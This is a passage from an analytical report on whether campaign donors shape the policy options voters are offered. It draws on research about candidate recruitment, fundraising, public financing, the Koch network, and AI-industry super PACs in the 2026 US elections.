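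The United States loosened its campaign finance rules in 2010 with *Citizens United*. Guosong Xu, Ilona Babenko and Viktar Fedaseyeu found that large donors' contributions caused legislators to vote more in line with the wealthy and less in line with the poor, according to Rotterdam School of Management (2024). This is evidence that donations matter in American politics, though it concerns politicians who had already won office.

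### Influence without donations

Politicians' own backgrounds could explain why the affluent do well in so many countries. Few legislators anywhere have come from working-class jobs. *How to Elect More Working-Class Americans and Why It Matters* argues that in nearly all elections, workers are less able to take on the personal burden of running for office, and the people who recruit candidates know this and pass them over. A country could ban every private donation and still have this problem. Carnes and Lupu (2023), in *Working-Class Officeholding in the OECD*, found that workers hold office more often where unions are stronger and incomes more equal.

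Elkjær and Klitgaard object that although the educated middle class is well represented in European parliaments, its views still seem to count for less than those of the rich. The objection is weaker if class is defined by income, because most members of the German, Dutch, Norwegian and Swedish parliaments are in the top 20% or 30% of earners.

Unequal turnout is a less convincing explanation. Poorer people vote less, so politicians have less reason to please them. But turnout is higher in most of Europe than in the United States, and the affluent still have an advantage there. Turnout also can't easily explain why the rich have so much more influence than the middle class.

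Governments might also favour the affluent because they depend on private investment. If so, the bias should be strongest on taxes, welfare and regulation, but in the four north-west European countries it was no stronger on economic and welfare issues than on others. This is some evidence against the explanation, but the affluent in these surveys own far less capital than the people who decide where to build a factory or data centre. Surveys also omit any tax proposal that parties dropped before pollsters could ask about it.

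The influence may also run the other way. Affluent people follow politics more closely, so they may learn which proposals politicians consider realistic and come to support those. Policy would then match their views even if no politician had listened to them.

### AI and work in 33 parliaments

If limits on campaign money leave voters with more options, countries with less private campaign money might offer a wider range of AI policies. The broadest evidence so far comes from *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026), which uses 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments, including the US Congress, between January 2023 and April 2026. Chueri and Törnberg searched for terms related to AI and automation, then used a Google language model to pick out 5,317 speeches about AI and work. The model agreed with a human coder on 97.8% of a test set.

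AI came up in 1.06% of speeches in 2023 and 1.70% in early 2026. Among speeches that mentioned AI, the share connecting it with work rose from 18% to a third. Party families raised AI about equally often but described it very differently.

| Party family | AI's effect on work | Most common response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | A threat in about nine of ten speeches that took a view | Regulation and restriction |
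| Greens | More often a threat | Regulation and support for adoption about equally |
| Social democrats | Threat and opportunity about equally | Support for adoption |
| Christian democrats, liberals, conservatives and radical right | An opportunity in 80–86% of speeches that took a view | Support for adoption |

The radical right's position is surprising because workers whose jobs are exposed to automation are more likely to vote for radical right parties. Governing parties were also more favourable to AI than opposition parties, even after Chueri and Törnberg accounted for party family and country.

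Of the responses that speakers mentioned, 55.2% were about investing in AI or helping people and firms adopt it, 21.8% about regulating or restricting it, 20.6% about training and only 2.3% about compensating people who lose out. Compensation was defined broadly enough to include redistribution and a basic income, but nearly all the examples were conventional ones such as unemployment benefits or shorter working hours. Within regulation, the largest topic was copyright and the protection of creative work, while control over how employers use algorithms made up just 13%.

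Compensation was marginal in almost every country, including those where campaigns depend much less on private donors. American campaign money therefore can't be the whole reason that politicians rarely discuss sharing the gains from AI. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that too few people may have lost out to AI so far for politicians to organise around them. If so, compensation could become more prominent as job losses become visible.

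The categories don't closely match the main proposals for governing AI. Taxes on robots count as regulation, for example, and public ownership has no category of its own. The speeches are also about work, so they provide little evidence about licensing or a pause in AI development.

The study also can't show whether voters elsewhere have more choice than Americans, because the average tone of a country's speeches doesn't measure the range of options. American speeches leaned strongly towards opportunity, as did those in Canada, Taiwan and Germany, while speeches in Spain, Chile, Belgium and Italy put more emphasis on threats. Germany's parliament is optimistic overall, yet Germans can vote for Die Linke, a left-wing party that wants public limits on how AI is used at work. Americans have no radical-left party of that size, but Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez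 have proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centres. Parliamentary records also leave out candidates who lost, though they were among the options voters had.

Even if Germans do have more options, the voting system may be the reason. Proportional representation gives small parties seats that they would rarely win in American districts. To isolate the effect of money, researchers would have to compare countries with similar voting systems but different funding rules, and check which AI policies from a fixed list appeared in party platforms before each election. They may also get new chances to study one country over time if private money becomes more prominent there. Piccio expects this to happen in Western Europe, despite finding no clear move towards deregulation in the rules on private party funding in 15 democracies there.

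## Do donors decide who can run for office?

Party platforms and parliamentary speeches come from people whose campaigns reached voters. Many others consider running but don't, or drop out before anyone can vote for them. Lawrence Lessig argues that candidates need donors' support before they can compete for votes. If he is right, some of these people didn't run or dropped out because they lacked that support.

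American researchers have studied how candidates are filtered at each stage, from the decision to enter a race through the primary. The difficulty at every stage is that donors like to back winners, so a candidate may have money because she was going to do well anyway.

### Who considers running

About half of the American labour force works in manual, service or clerical jobs, but fewer than 2% of state legislators in 2023 came from those jobs, according to Duke University's *Less Than 2 Percent Of State Legislators Are From The Working Class* (2024). Most of this gap arises before anyone votes. Nicholas Carnes and Noam Lupu report in *How to Elect More Working-Class Americans and Why It Matters* that people from working-class jobs made up 1% of candidates in House primaries from 2008 to 2016. People in other jobs were therefore roughly 100 times as likely to run.

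In a 2015 national survey, workers with the qualities that voters and party leaders want were as interested in running for office as similar professionals, Carnes told Good Authority. In experiments with hypothetical candidates, voters like workers about as much as other candidates. Workers and professionals are about equally likely to dread fundraising, but workers more often say that they can't give up their income or their job to campaign.

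Local party officials usually don't recruit workers to run for office, but they are more likely to if workers sit on the party's board or if the officials themselves have lower incomes. Carnes concludes that officials mostly recruit people they know. Some officials also worry that workers would be poor fundraisers, so donors may influence recruitment without taking part in it.

Still, donors are probably not the main obstacle to workers running for office. About 2% of members of Congress came from low-paid jobs in 1954, when campaigns cost far less, and the figure is about the same today. Workers are also rare in the parliaments of countries with cheap elections. The surveys suggest that lack of interest is probably not the reason, but they can't show how many workers would run if someone covered their living costs, because hardly anyone has tried this. A candidate school run by New Jersey's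 trade unions advertises a 78% win rate for its graduates, though it may attract people who would have won without it.

Carnes and Lupu also report that a politician's former job is a better predictor of the policies they support than their education, wealth or parents' status. If so, voters who never see a warehouse worker on the ballot are probably missing some policy options too, perhaps including help for people whose jobs AI replaces.

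### The first months of fundraising

The Stanford political scientist Adam Bonica collected the educational and professional backgrounds of all 5,005 people who ran for Congress between 2010 and 2014. In *Professional Networks, Early Fundraising, and Electoral Success* (2016), he reports that the candidate who raised the most money won 79% of contested primaries. A model that included candidates' experience, education and occupation, but not money, predicted the winner only 58% of the time.

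This doesn't show that money wins primaries. If the more popular of two candidates had an 85% chance of winning regardless of money, and donors recognised her and gave her more in 90% of races, the top fundraiser would still win 78% of the time (0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15).

*Why Are There So Many Lawyers in Congress?* (Bonica, 2020) shows where candidates' early money came from. Lawyers are 0.4% of voting-age Americans, but they held 39% of House seats and 56% of Senate seats in the Congress elected in 2016. In the first 90 days of a House campaign, lawyers who weren't incumbents raised an average of $96,098, compared with $44,012 for other candidates and $27,862 for people without a four-year degree.

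Much of the lawyers' fundraising advantage came from other lawyers. Around seven in ten experienced graduates of Harvard's and Yale's law schools have donated to a campaign, so a classmate who runs has many potential donors. In experiments, voters rate candidates lower for having a legal background, so voter preference doesn't explain the lawyers' success. The fundraising gap was similar among candidates who had never held office, so previous office doesn't explain it either. But lawyers may be better at choosing races they can win, which would also attract money.

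Danielle Thomsen of the University of California, Irvine, argues in her book that early money attracts attention from donors and reporters, and later helps the winners get better committee seats, according to UC Irvine's *The Money Signal* (2026). Her data on House races from 1980 to 2022 cover nearly 26,000 candidates who weren't incumbents, including 2,283 who raised money but never appeared on a primary ballot. There were 22 of these dropouts in 1990 and 331 in 2022.

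The table gives her estimates of the chance that a candidate drops out if their first financial report shows they raised a fifth as much as the leading early fundraiser. The estimates are for open seats, where no incumbent is running.

| Candidate | 1980–98 | 2000–22 |
|---|---|---|
| Has held elected office | 7% | 24% |
| Has never held elected office | 4% | 15% |

Experienced politicians are usually the strongest contenders, so voters can lose a real contest when one drops out. Thomsen looked at primaries for open seats that the party could win, where an experienced candidate had dropped out. In 46% of them, at most one experienced candidate remained on the ballot.

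Thomsen checked whether the dropouts were worse candidates by comparing nearly 800 state legislators who ran for the House between 2000 and 2016. She used a score that combines how many bills each legislator sponsored, how far the bills got and how much they mattered. The typical dropout scored 1.03 and the typical candidate who stayed in scored 0.99, so donors don't seem to have been screening out ineffective lawmakers. The score doesn't measure charm or local support, though, so they may have been screening out unpopular ones. In *Money Signal*, an excerpt from her book published by Social Policy, Thomsen writes that she does not try to separate money from the qualities it stands for.

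Donors' deaths provide a better test of cause and effect, because a candidate's prospects don't affect when a donor dies. Battaglini and co-authors found that congressional candidates became less likely to win later elections after a top donor died. The donors' own gifts were too small to explain the effect, which was stronger when the donor was prominent. The researchers think the candidates also lost access to the donor's friends and contacts.

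Elected candidates whose top donor died also moved closer to their party and worked on fewer policy areas, which doesn't fit the idea that donors narrow politics. A rich patron may give some politicians the independence to take up unusual issues, as the pluralist would expect. But everyone in the study already had a major donor, so it provides no evidence about people who never found one.

*No Experience Required* finds that from 2016 to 2020, political newcomers were more likely to win a primary if they had raised more early money outside their district. In earlier elections, money from inside the district was the best predictor of winning. Newcomers may now depend less on having rich neighbours, and a donor in San Francisco can help start a campaign in Ohio. But distant donors may also have chosen newcomers who were already doing well.

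### Party insiders and the primary

American parties seldom endorse anyone openly before a primary, so the political scientist Hans Hassell looked for indirect signs of their support. For every declared House and Senate candidate from 2004 to 2014, he counted the donors who had also given to the party's own congressional campaign committee. In Colorado's 2010 Republican Senate primary, Jane Norton and Ken Buck each raised more than $2 million from individuals. Norton received over 200 donations from these donors and Buck, whom reporters called the outsider, received 58, but Buck won the primary.

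He was an exception. Hassell writes for Good Authority that almost 80% of party-backed Senate candidates and 70% of party-backed House candidates won their primaries. He also writes that Senate candidates without party support were almost 50% more likely to drop out than those with a lot of it, but in an interview with the Niskanen Center he put the difference at roughly 50 percentage points, which would be a much larger effect.

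Hassell's data suggest that parties don't simply back whoever raises the most money. Candidates tended to raise more after the party supported them, but good fundraising didn't predict later party support. In competitive districts, candidates whose party support declined were more likely to drop out, even after Hassell accounted for how much they had raised, according to Washington Monthly. He can't rule out that insiders had seen private polls or were good at guessing who would win.

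Insiders can also help or harm a candidate in ways that don't involve money. A former party staffer told Hassell about a candidate who asked the national party to suggest a press secretary. Party leaders wanted the candidate to lose, so they recommended the worst one they knew in the state.

Both parties tended to prefer moderates, and Hassell found this preference even in seats that were completely safe or completely hopeless, as The Intercept (2018) reports. Party insiders therefore seem to want moderates for their own sake, not just to win close elections, and they may be keeping less conventional ideas away from general-election voters. After the Tea Party's victories in 2010, however, Republican insiders began to favour more conservative candidates, so insiders' preferences can change when different people control the party. Hassell's data end in 2014, and Albert and La Raja argue in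 a 2025 paper that party institutions have broken down, making it easier for insurgents to win nominations.

Money can have unpredictable effects in a primary. In February 2026, a former progressive organiser named Mejia won the Democratic primary for a House seat in New Jersey against nearly a dozen opponents. Five of them had raised more than her $420,000, including Tom Malinowski, who had $1.2 million and came second. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the pro-Israel group AIPAC inadvertently helped her by spending $2.3 million against Malinowski. That spending may have decided the primary, but it didn't get the donors the candidate they wanted.

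### Changing the limits on donations

New campaign finance laws allow a different kind of test, because they affect promising and unpromising candidates alike. Michael Barber of Brigham Young University compared state legislatures under different contribution limits. When he described the study in 2015, Utah did not limit how much a person could give to a candidate for the state legislature, while neighbouring Colorado allowed $200. Other states that previously had no limits, including California and Ohio, had introduced them.

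Good Authority's *Which kinds of campaign donations lead to more polarized legislatures?* (2015) reports that voters ended up with more extreme legislators when individuals could give more, and more moderate ones when PACs could give more. Barber attributes this to individuals giving to candidates who share their views, while PACs want a working relationship with whoever writes the laws.

The comparison is imperfect because states may change their limits when their politics are changing for other reasons. Chicago Policy Review's *Money and Polarization* adds that the results are hard to extend beyond state legislatures. The AI super PACs also mix Barber's two types. Leading the Future supports politicians of both parties, as a PAC seeking access would, but four individuals supplied nearly all of its main committee's money in its first months.

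If a lower limit on individual donations leads both parties to nominate moderates, it could reduce rich people's influence and still leave voters with fewer distinct options. Two moderates may differ less on AI policy than a candidate who wants to nationalise AI companies and one who wants to abolish every rule on them.

### Public grants in Maine, Arizona and Connecticut

Maine and Arizona offer public grants to qualifying candidates for the state legislature. If private donors were keeping legislators close to the donors' views, legislators who took the grants should vote differently from those who didn't. Masket and Miller found essentially no important difference between the two groups in either state. *Do Campaign Donors Influence Polarization?* (2016) likewise found almost no ideological change when legislators moved to public financing. A working-paper version of that study (Harden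 2014) found this in both committee and full-chamber votes.

Using data from Maine, Arizona and Connecticut, Kilborn and Vishwanath (2022) found in *Public Money Talks Too* that publicly funded legislators were more extreme and represented their constituents less well. One possible reason is that public money helps candidates whom private donors would have turned away.

The studies may disagree partly because they test different things. Following a legislator who switches to public money shows whether donors had been influencing her votes, but not whether the grants helped new kinds of people get elected. However, Masket and Miller compared publicly and privately funded legislators directly and still found no difference, so the disagreement remains.

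If Kilborn and Vishwanath are right, private funding had been keeping some candidates out, as Lessig would expect. Many of those candidates would also have held views their constituents didn't share, so having more options on the ballot wouldn't necessarily give voters ones they liked.

Public grants haven't brought in poorer candidates either. *Public Campaign Financing, Candidate Socioeconomic Diversity, and Representational Inequality* (Kilborn, 2021) studied Connecticut. According to PoliSciData, a website that summarises political research, people of lower social and economic status were less likely to run when public financing was available, and those who ran with public money were less likely to win. Carnes had found no increase in working-class politicians in places with public financing. A grant that pays for campaign expenses such as leaflets doesn't replace the wages a candidate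 loses while campaigning.

### Matching funds and vouchers

New York City adds public money to small donations. At a hypothetical rate of six public dollars for each private one, ten donations of $100 would bring a candidate $7,000, as much as two donations at the federal maximum of $3,500. According to testimony from New York City, about 90% of the city's primary candidates and about two-thirds of its general election candidates typically join the program. These rates show that candidates want the money. To find out whether matching also persuades new people to run, researchers would have to compare the city's races with similar races elsewhere that have no matching.

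Barber warned in Good Authority that reforms that give small donors more weight might polarise legislatures further. Malbin rejects the claim that small donors cause extremism and defends matching their donations with public money.

Seattle has tried something closer to Lessig's proposal. Since 2017, the city has sent every registered voter four $25 vouchers in each local election year. Voters can give them to candidates who accept lower contribution limits and a spending cap. Alan Griffith and Thomas Noonen compared Seattle's first two elections under the scheme with earlier ones and with elections in other cities in Washington and California. They found that the number of candidates rose by 86% and the number of donors per race by 350% (University of Washington, 2022). Incumbents also became much less likely to win.

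These effects are large, especially since residents used only 2% to 5% of the vouchers. But the vouchers may not have caused all of them. The same ballot measure banned donations from lobbyists and city contractors, and candidates who took vouchers had to accept the stricter limits.

Seattle's campaign finance vouchers brought in new donors who looked much like the existing ones. Yorgason (2024), in *Campaign Finance Vouchers Do Not Expand the Diversity of Donors*, followed 146,626 people who were on the city's voter rolls throughout nine city elections from 2005 to 2021. Participation rose most among groups that were already over-represented, including white, older and richer residents. For every 100 new donors from the second-poorest tenth of the income scale, there were about 117 from the second-richest tenth.

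Jennifer Heerwig and Brian McCabe are more positive in their 2025 book on the scheme. They agree that older, white and affluent residents use vouchers more, but find that the gaps are much smaller than among people who give cash, according to Sludge (2025). Both accounts can be right about income, because Yorgason also found that voucher users were less wealthy than cash donors, apparently because many less wealthy donors switched to vouchers while the rich kept giving cash. Yorgason's main sample leaves out anyone who was too young to vote in 2005 or moved to Seattle later, so it could miss some of the people whom vouchers brought into donating.

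The two accounts differ more directly on candidates. Heerwig and McCabe report that candidates have become more diverse. Yorgason found that their age, sex, race and income were similar before and after the vouchers, and that the biggest changes in sex and race came before the vouchers. If Yorgason is right, Seattle got many more candidates but roughly the same demographic mix. More candidates could still give voters more policies to choose from, but neither account measures whether they did.

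### What the candidates promised

Almost none of this research includes data on what candidates offered voters. Thomsen measured money and experience, the Seattle studies counted people, and the work on Maine and Arizona used votes legislators cast once in office.

The closest evidence on this question is Jordan Kujala's 2020 study of House elections from 2002 to 2010. It found that nominees were ideologically closer to their party's donors than to primary voters or the wider electorate, according to PoliSciData's *Partisan Donors Drive Congressional Polarization in US Elections*. Donors may have chosen candidates who already agreed with them, or candidates may have moved towards the donors. In either case, voters would face nominees with positions close to those of donors.

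But a candidate's position on a left–right scale doesn't show which policies they support. Two equally left-wing nominees could disagree about whether AI companies should need a licence, and a third might never mention it. Hassell told the Niskanen Center that researchers have paid little attention to what candidates talk about in primaries. The French study of the ban on corporate donations could examine what candidates said because it had their manifestos.

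American researchers could build something similar by saving the campaign website of everyone who registers to run for the House, recording which AI policies each candidate supports, and tracking who drops out after the first fundraising reports. If candidates who wanted to tax AI fortunes raised less and quit more often than others with the same experience and early poll standing, that would be much stronger evidence of a menu effect than anything in the current research. This method would still miss people who decided not to run before they registered, and only surveys like Carnes's can reach them.

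## How organised donor networks change what parties offer

Other people may spend years developing and promoting a policy before a candidate puts it on her campaign website. Since the early 2000s, some of the richest Americans have paid for that work together. *When Political Mega-Donors Join Forces* (Hertel-Fernandez, Skocpol and Sclar, 2018) compares two groups of these donors: the Koch network, which wants lower taxes and less regulation, and the Democracy Alliance, which funds liberal and left-wing causes.

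### More than a collection of cheques

Some political jobs need funding every year, such as a researcher who spends two years on a policy that no candidate yet supports, or an organiser who is still in the state capital when the legislature meets. A cheque sent to a candidate in October may help her win in November, but it won't pay for those jobs.

Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues identify five features that together set the two networks apart from super PACs and ordinary interest groups. Members give at least a fixed amount each year. The networks plan beyond the next election, work on many issues and fund sets of organisations as well as candidates. Members also meet twice a year, usually at expensive resorts, where they make friends, hear from politicians and come to share political ideas.

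Both networks began before the *Citizens United* ruling. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues think the networks could do much of their work under strict or loose campaign finance rules. If so, limits on donations to candidates and super PACs would leave most of this influence in place.

### The Koch network and the Democracy Alliance

Charles and David Koch, whose wealth came from their family's industrial company, held their first donor seminar in 2003. Fewer than 20 business leaders came, and they sat through dry lectures on libertarian philosophy. Attendance grew quickly after Barack Obama became president. The Democracy Alliance, a liberal donor network, started in 2005, after the Democrats lost the 2004 presidential election. Its founder, the former Clinton administration official Rob Stein, had toured the country showing rich liberals how conservative families had built think tanks and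 media groups over decades.

| | Koch network | Democracy Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Over 200 people at a 2010 seminar, later over 400 | 82 members in 2005 and 113 in 2016, counting a family, union or foundation as one |
| Minimum contribution | $100,000 a year | For individuals, $30,000 a year in dues and $200,000 in donations |
| Money | Up to $889 million planned for 2015–16 | About $146 million in 2016 |
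| Who chooses the recipients | Mostly the Kochs and their close associates | Each member, from an approved list |
| Main recipients | Organisations the network runs itself | 43 recommended groups and funds, and 143 other approved groups |

The Koch figures are less certain than the Alliance figures because Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues pieced them together from tax filings, news reports and documents that people had leaked or left in hotel rooms. The Alliance gave the researchers much of its material, and Skocpol had spoken at three of its conferences.

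The networks also ran their meetings differently. At a Koch seminar, donors heard a planned sequence of talks about threats to economic freedom and the strategy for countering them, mostly from people who ran the network's own organisations. At an Alliance conference, the leaders of dozens of independent groups competed for the members' attention, and one session in 2010 had ten speakers. In 2016 the Alliance's money would have averaged less than $800,000 per approved group.

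The most important Koch organisation is Americans for Prosperity (AFP), which the brothers set up in 2004. Skocpol and Hertel-Fernandez (2016) report in *The Koch Effect* that by 2015 it had paid directors in 34 states, home to four-fifths of Americans. These directors lobby legislators, organise protests and keep in touch with volunteers between elections. AFP had nearly 2.5 million volunteers on its lists, but they didn't elect its leaders or choose its priorities.

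AFP also provides careers for people in Republican politics. Of the 58 state directors Skocpol and Hertel-Fernandez traced, two-thirds had already worked on Republican campaigns or for Republican officials, and nearly a third later moved into such jobs. In Tennessee, Andrew Ogles helped elect a large Republican majority to the state legislature in November 2014 and then became AFP's state director. Within months he was running advertisements and sending canvassers against some of those legislators because they were open to expanding Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The state's popular Republican governor had proposed the expansion, and hospitals and the Chamber of Commerce supported it, but the legislature did not pass it.

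### Why the networks had different effects

Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues think the Koch network changed American politics much more than the Alliance did, and that the main reason was how each was organised. The Alliance's founders wanted to concentrate on a few effective groups, but many of the donors they recruited already had favourite causes and pressed to have them added to the list of recommended groups. The list grew from 9 groups in 2005 to 32 in 2008, and every group on it had a reason to resist removal.

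The Koch network could change course faster. After Obama's re-election in 2012, its leaders postponed their next seminar until they had worked out what went wrong, then largely stopped giving political grants to outside groups. In 2013–14 the two networks gave roughly similar amounts to openly political organisations, but the Koch money went mostly to eight of the network's own, while the Alliance's went to many dozens. Because the totals were similar, total spending is a less likely explanation for the networks' different results.

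In 2012 the Supreme Court let each state decide whether to expand Medicaid. AFP already had staff in dozens of states whom it could assign to the fight, but the Alliance had no equivalent. Only eight sessions or events at the Alliance's conferences from spring 2010 to autumn 2015 mentioned the health reform law. An earlier coalition of about 900 organisations had campaigned for the law with 45 state directors, but it mostly shut down at the end of 2013, while many states were still deciding.

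Another possible explanation is that rich conservatives outnumber rich liberals, but about 40% of donors on the *Forbes* list of the 400 richest Americans leaned Democratic in 2012, and the Alliance at first had more members than the Koch seminars. Rich conservatives might also agree with each other more than rich liberals do. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues reply that Koch donors disagreed about abortion, business subsidies and Donald Trump, but the researchers had no survey of either group's members, so they can't rule this explanation out.

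The Alliance's rules may also have resulted from who its donors were. People who already supported many separate causes would probably have refused to hand their money to a central leadership, so the Alliance might never have attracted them under Koch-style rules. The two networks also had different tasks. The Koch network often wanted to stop new laws, which is usually easier than passing them. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues reply that stopping Medicaid expansion was unusually hard, because it meant persuading Republican states to turn down large sums of federal money that business groups wanted them to take.

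### Model bills

A network that wants the same law in many states can write it once as a model bill, a draft that legislators can introduce with few changes. The best-known source of model bills is the American Legislative Exchange Council, or ALEC, where corporate lobbyists and mostly Republican state legislators write them together. ALEC is older than the Koch seminars and separate from them, though the Kochs' company has helped fund it. Groups on the left write model bills too, including the State Innovation Exchange, which the Democracy Alliance began recommending to its members in 2014.

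Copying is fairly easy to detect because wording from the drafts remains in the bills. *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, by Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin, compares nearly 1,000 leaked ALEC proposals with the bills that state legislators introduced or passed between 1995 and 2013. Nonprofit Quarterly describes a separate text analysis by Jackman, which found that legislators do introduce ALEC's drafts word for word.

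In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, Hertel-Fernandez (2014) concluded that the legislators who use model bills are those who sympathise with business and lack the time or staff to write laws themselves. According to his summary for LSE (2014), states were more likely to pass ALEC's model bills in 1995 if their legislators were more conservative or spent less time on policy, or if the state spent less on its legislature. He acknowledged that a single year of data could miss other differences between the states.

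The finding about time and staff suggests that donors can influence policy by supplying help, without threats or campaign donations. But matching text shows only where a bill's wording came from. A conservative legislature might have passed a similar law anyway, perhaps by copying another state's. *Model Bills, State Imitation, and the Political Safeguards of Federalism* argues that researchers should compare model bills with other sources, such as other states' laws, before concluding that special interests dominate state legislatures. Text matching also misses ideas that legislators reword.

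Model bills mainly affect what legislators consider once they are in office, so they don't in themselves change the choices offered to voters. They could do so if candidates later campaign on the drafts, or if a party comes to treat them as its standard policy. *Ghostwriting the Government*, in the Harvard Political Review, points out that the bills don't name the groups that wrote them. Voters would therefore find it hard to notice those groups' influence on what they are offered.

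### Did the Koch network move the Republicans?

Republican positions moved towards the network's. Since 2007 AFP has scored members of Congress on how often they vote its way. The average Republican score rose from 73% that year to 88% in 2015, although AFP chooses which votes to count. AFP also asks politicians to pledge to oppose any climate law that would increase government revenue, which would rule out most carbon taxes. Between the Congresses of 2009–10 and 2013–14, the share of Republicans who had signed the pledge rose from 46% to 61% in the House and from 26% to 56% in the Senate.

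Skocpol and Hertel-Fernandez point out that the signers disagreed with their voters. In the places they represented, an average of 73% of residents wanted the government to regulate carbon dioxide as a pollutant. But the gap may be smaller than it looks, because the pledge is about revenue, and someone can support regulation while opposing a new tax.

The rise in signatures also doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. If 46 of a party's 100 members have signed and 40 new members join who all sign, the share rises to 61% without any existing member changing their mind. This could still be candidate filtering if the network helped choose the new members, and there is some evidence that it did. A consulting firm in the network helped recruit Joni Ernst, a little-known state politician who won a Senate seat in Iowa in 2014. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found that Koch donors gave her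 more after she spoke at their seminar that summer.

The network's influence is easiest to see where it disagreed with big business, because corporate lobbying can't explain what Republicans did in those cases. The Export-Import Bank, a government agency, guarantees loans to foreign buyers of American goods, which mostly benefits Boeing, Caterpillar and General Electric. Congress had renewed the bank for decades with little debate. After a campaign by AFP and other Koch groups, the Republican-led Congress let the bank's lending powers lapse in June 2015, though business lobbyists got it renewed that December. *Billionaires against Big Business* (Skocpol 2016) also found that the network and the Chamber of Commerce increasingly disagreed about votes in Congress between 2007 and 2014.

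Republicans might have moved right even without the donors. The party had been doing so since the 1990s, before the seminars existed, and very conservative voters often dominate its primaries. Obama's election angered many of these voters at the same time as it drew rich donors to the Koch network. AFP's effect is also hard to isolate. In 2011, states with a paid AFP director were more likely to restrict public-sector unions, even after Skocpol and Hertel-Fernandez accounted for party control, union membership and unemployment. But AFP may have hired directors where it expected to win. It has since closed offices in some liberal states and expanded in conservative ones.

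A better test would compare states that were similar before AFP arrived. Researchers could record what Republican candidates promised in each election and see whether those promises changed sooner in states where AFP opened an office earlier.

The 2016 presidential election is the strongest evidence that the network's power had limits. The Koch brothers and many of their donors opposed Trump, but he won the Republican nomination. He promised tariffs, which contradicted the network's free-market principles, and strict limits on immigration, a subject AFP mostly avoided. Republican voters therefore got options that the party's best-organised donors had not wanted to offer. Corey Lewandowski, who ran Trump's campaign early that year, had once been AFP's director in New Hampshire, so people who build careers in a network don't always stay loyal to its policies.

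The network may still have had influence even though Trump won. It moved its money from the presidential race to Congress, and the tax cuts that Republicans passed in 2017 were much closer to its priorities than the tariffs were. Skocpol later described Trump's presidency as an uneasy combination of two separate extreme forces, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books. Many voters also cared about trade and immigration, and a famous candidate could raise those subjects without the network's help, whereas few voters were following the Export-Import Bank.

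### How AI donors compare

AI money funds some of the same activities as the Koch network, but through newer and more separate organisations. The table compares the Koch network with the two main AI election networks, Leading the Future and Public First, and with other AI policy groups.

| Feature | Koch network | AI donors and groups |
|---|---|---|
| Regular giving | A yearly minimum for every member | Large gifts from a few donors, who may stop |
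| Experience | Donor seminars since 2003 | Both election networks date from 2025 |
| Range of issues | Taxes, unions, health care, energy and others | Mostly AI |
| Affiliated organisations | Think tanks, AFP, a voter database and a super PAC | Nonprofits and super PACs |
| Scoring politicians | AFP's scorecards | Innovation Council Action plans a scorecard |
| Research and drafting | University programmes and think tanks | Companies, charities and coalitions with their own funders |

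Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit backed by the White House adviser David Sacks, plans to rate legislators on their support for President Trump's AI agenda and use the ratings to decide whom to help or oppose, according to Axios. This scorecard is the closest match to the methods of organised donor networks. Leading the Future also resembles these networks because it pools money centrally and passes it on. In the first three months of 2026, it sent $13 million to affiliated groups, including $3 million to a committee for state politics in Florida.

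The AI networks differ most from the Koch network in how regularly their donors give. Hundreds of people pledge money to the Koch network each year, so it can plan years ahead. Greg Brockman's decision not to give again shows how much Leading the Future depends on a few people's continued interest. Anthropic has given to Public First Action twice, but those gifts don't commit the company to a third.

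Research funding looks more like a long-term investment, as with Vitalik Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute or the institute Anthropic runs. The People's AI Action Plan, which labour and consumer groups backed, resembles the health reform coalition more than AFP, since a shared document doesn't give its supporters permanent staff in every state. These donors and groups also want different things and don't pool their money, so they don't form one network.

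Paying for staff may matter more than paying for advertisements. AI rules are technical, and Hertel-Fernandez's work suggests that legislators with little time or help are the most likely to use bills drafted by outside groups. A fellowship that places an AI specialist in a legislator's office provides expertise the office might otherwise lack, but it could also bring in the funder's view of which rules are realistic. Funders on any side of the debate can sponsor such fellowships. Researchers could track the careers of AI fellows and policy staff, as Skocpol and Hertel-Fernandez did with the directors of Americans for Prosperity. They could then check whether the offices these people joined took up their funders' proposals sooner than similar offices did.

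Leading the Future and Public First differ most clearly from AFP in their party politics. AFP worked to pull one party in one direction, with help from volunteers who mostly agreed with it. The two AI groups each support candidates from both parties, and they oppose each other on preemption. Leading the Future may find it harder to recruit volunteers than AFP did, because most Americans want more regulation of AI. In April 2026, advocacy organisations wrote to a group of Democrats urging them to refuse Leading the Future's support.

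Donors who fund both parties could limit voters' choices more than donors who fund only one. When Republicans signed AFP's climate pledge, people who wanted a carbon tax could still look for a Democrat who supported one. But if donors to both parties disliked the same AI policy, such as a tax on AI fortunes, voters might not find support for it in either party.

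## What AI money did in the 2026 US elections

AI donors copied the cryptocurrency industry's strategy of rewarding friends and attacking critics in both parties. The crypto industry's main super PAC network, Fairshake, made examples of a few politicians in 2024. It spent $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, $10 million against Katie Porter, who was running for the Senate in California, and $2 million against Jamaal Bowman, a New York congressman. All three lost. According to *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026), these defeats probably made many other candidates hesitant to propose rules for crypto. Leading the Future hoped to do the same for AI. One of its leaders, Josh Vlasto, had already worked on a similar effort for crypto, according to Future Caucus.

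Fairshake said Brown was leaving the Senate "thanks to our efforts". He was a Democrat in a state that Donald Trump won easily that year, so he might have lost anyway. But the threat of similar spending can still work if other politicians believe the money was decisive.

Brown won Ohio's other Senate seat in 2026, although crypto groups spent $64 million against him. Fairshake's spokesman still claimed victory in 86 of the 93 races where the network had spent money. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that the network had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the network's $154.5 million had gone to the losing side. White argues that members of Congress now have much less reason to fear the network.

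Both of Brown's results also fit the national trend, since Republicans did well in 2024 and Democrats won control of Congress in 2026. So the $64 million may have had little effect either way.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

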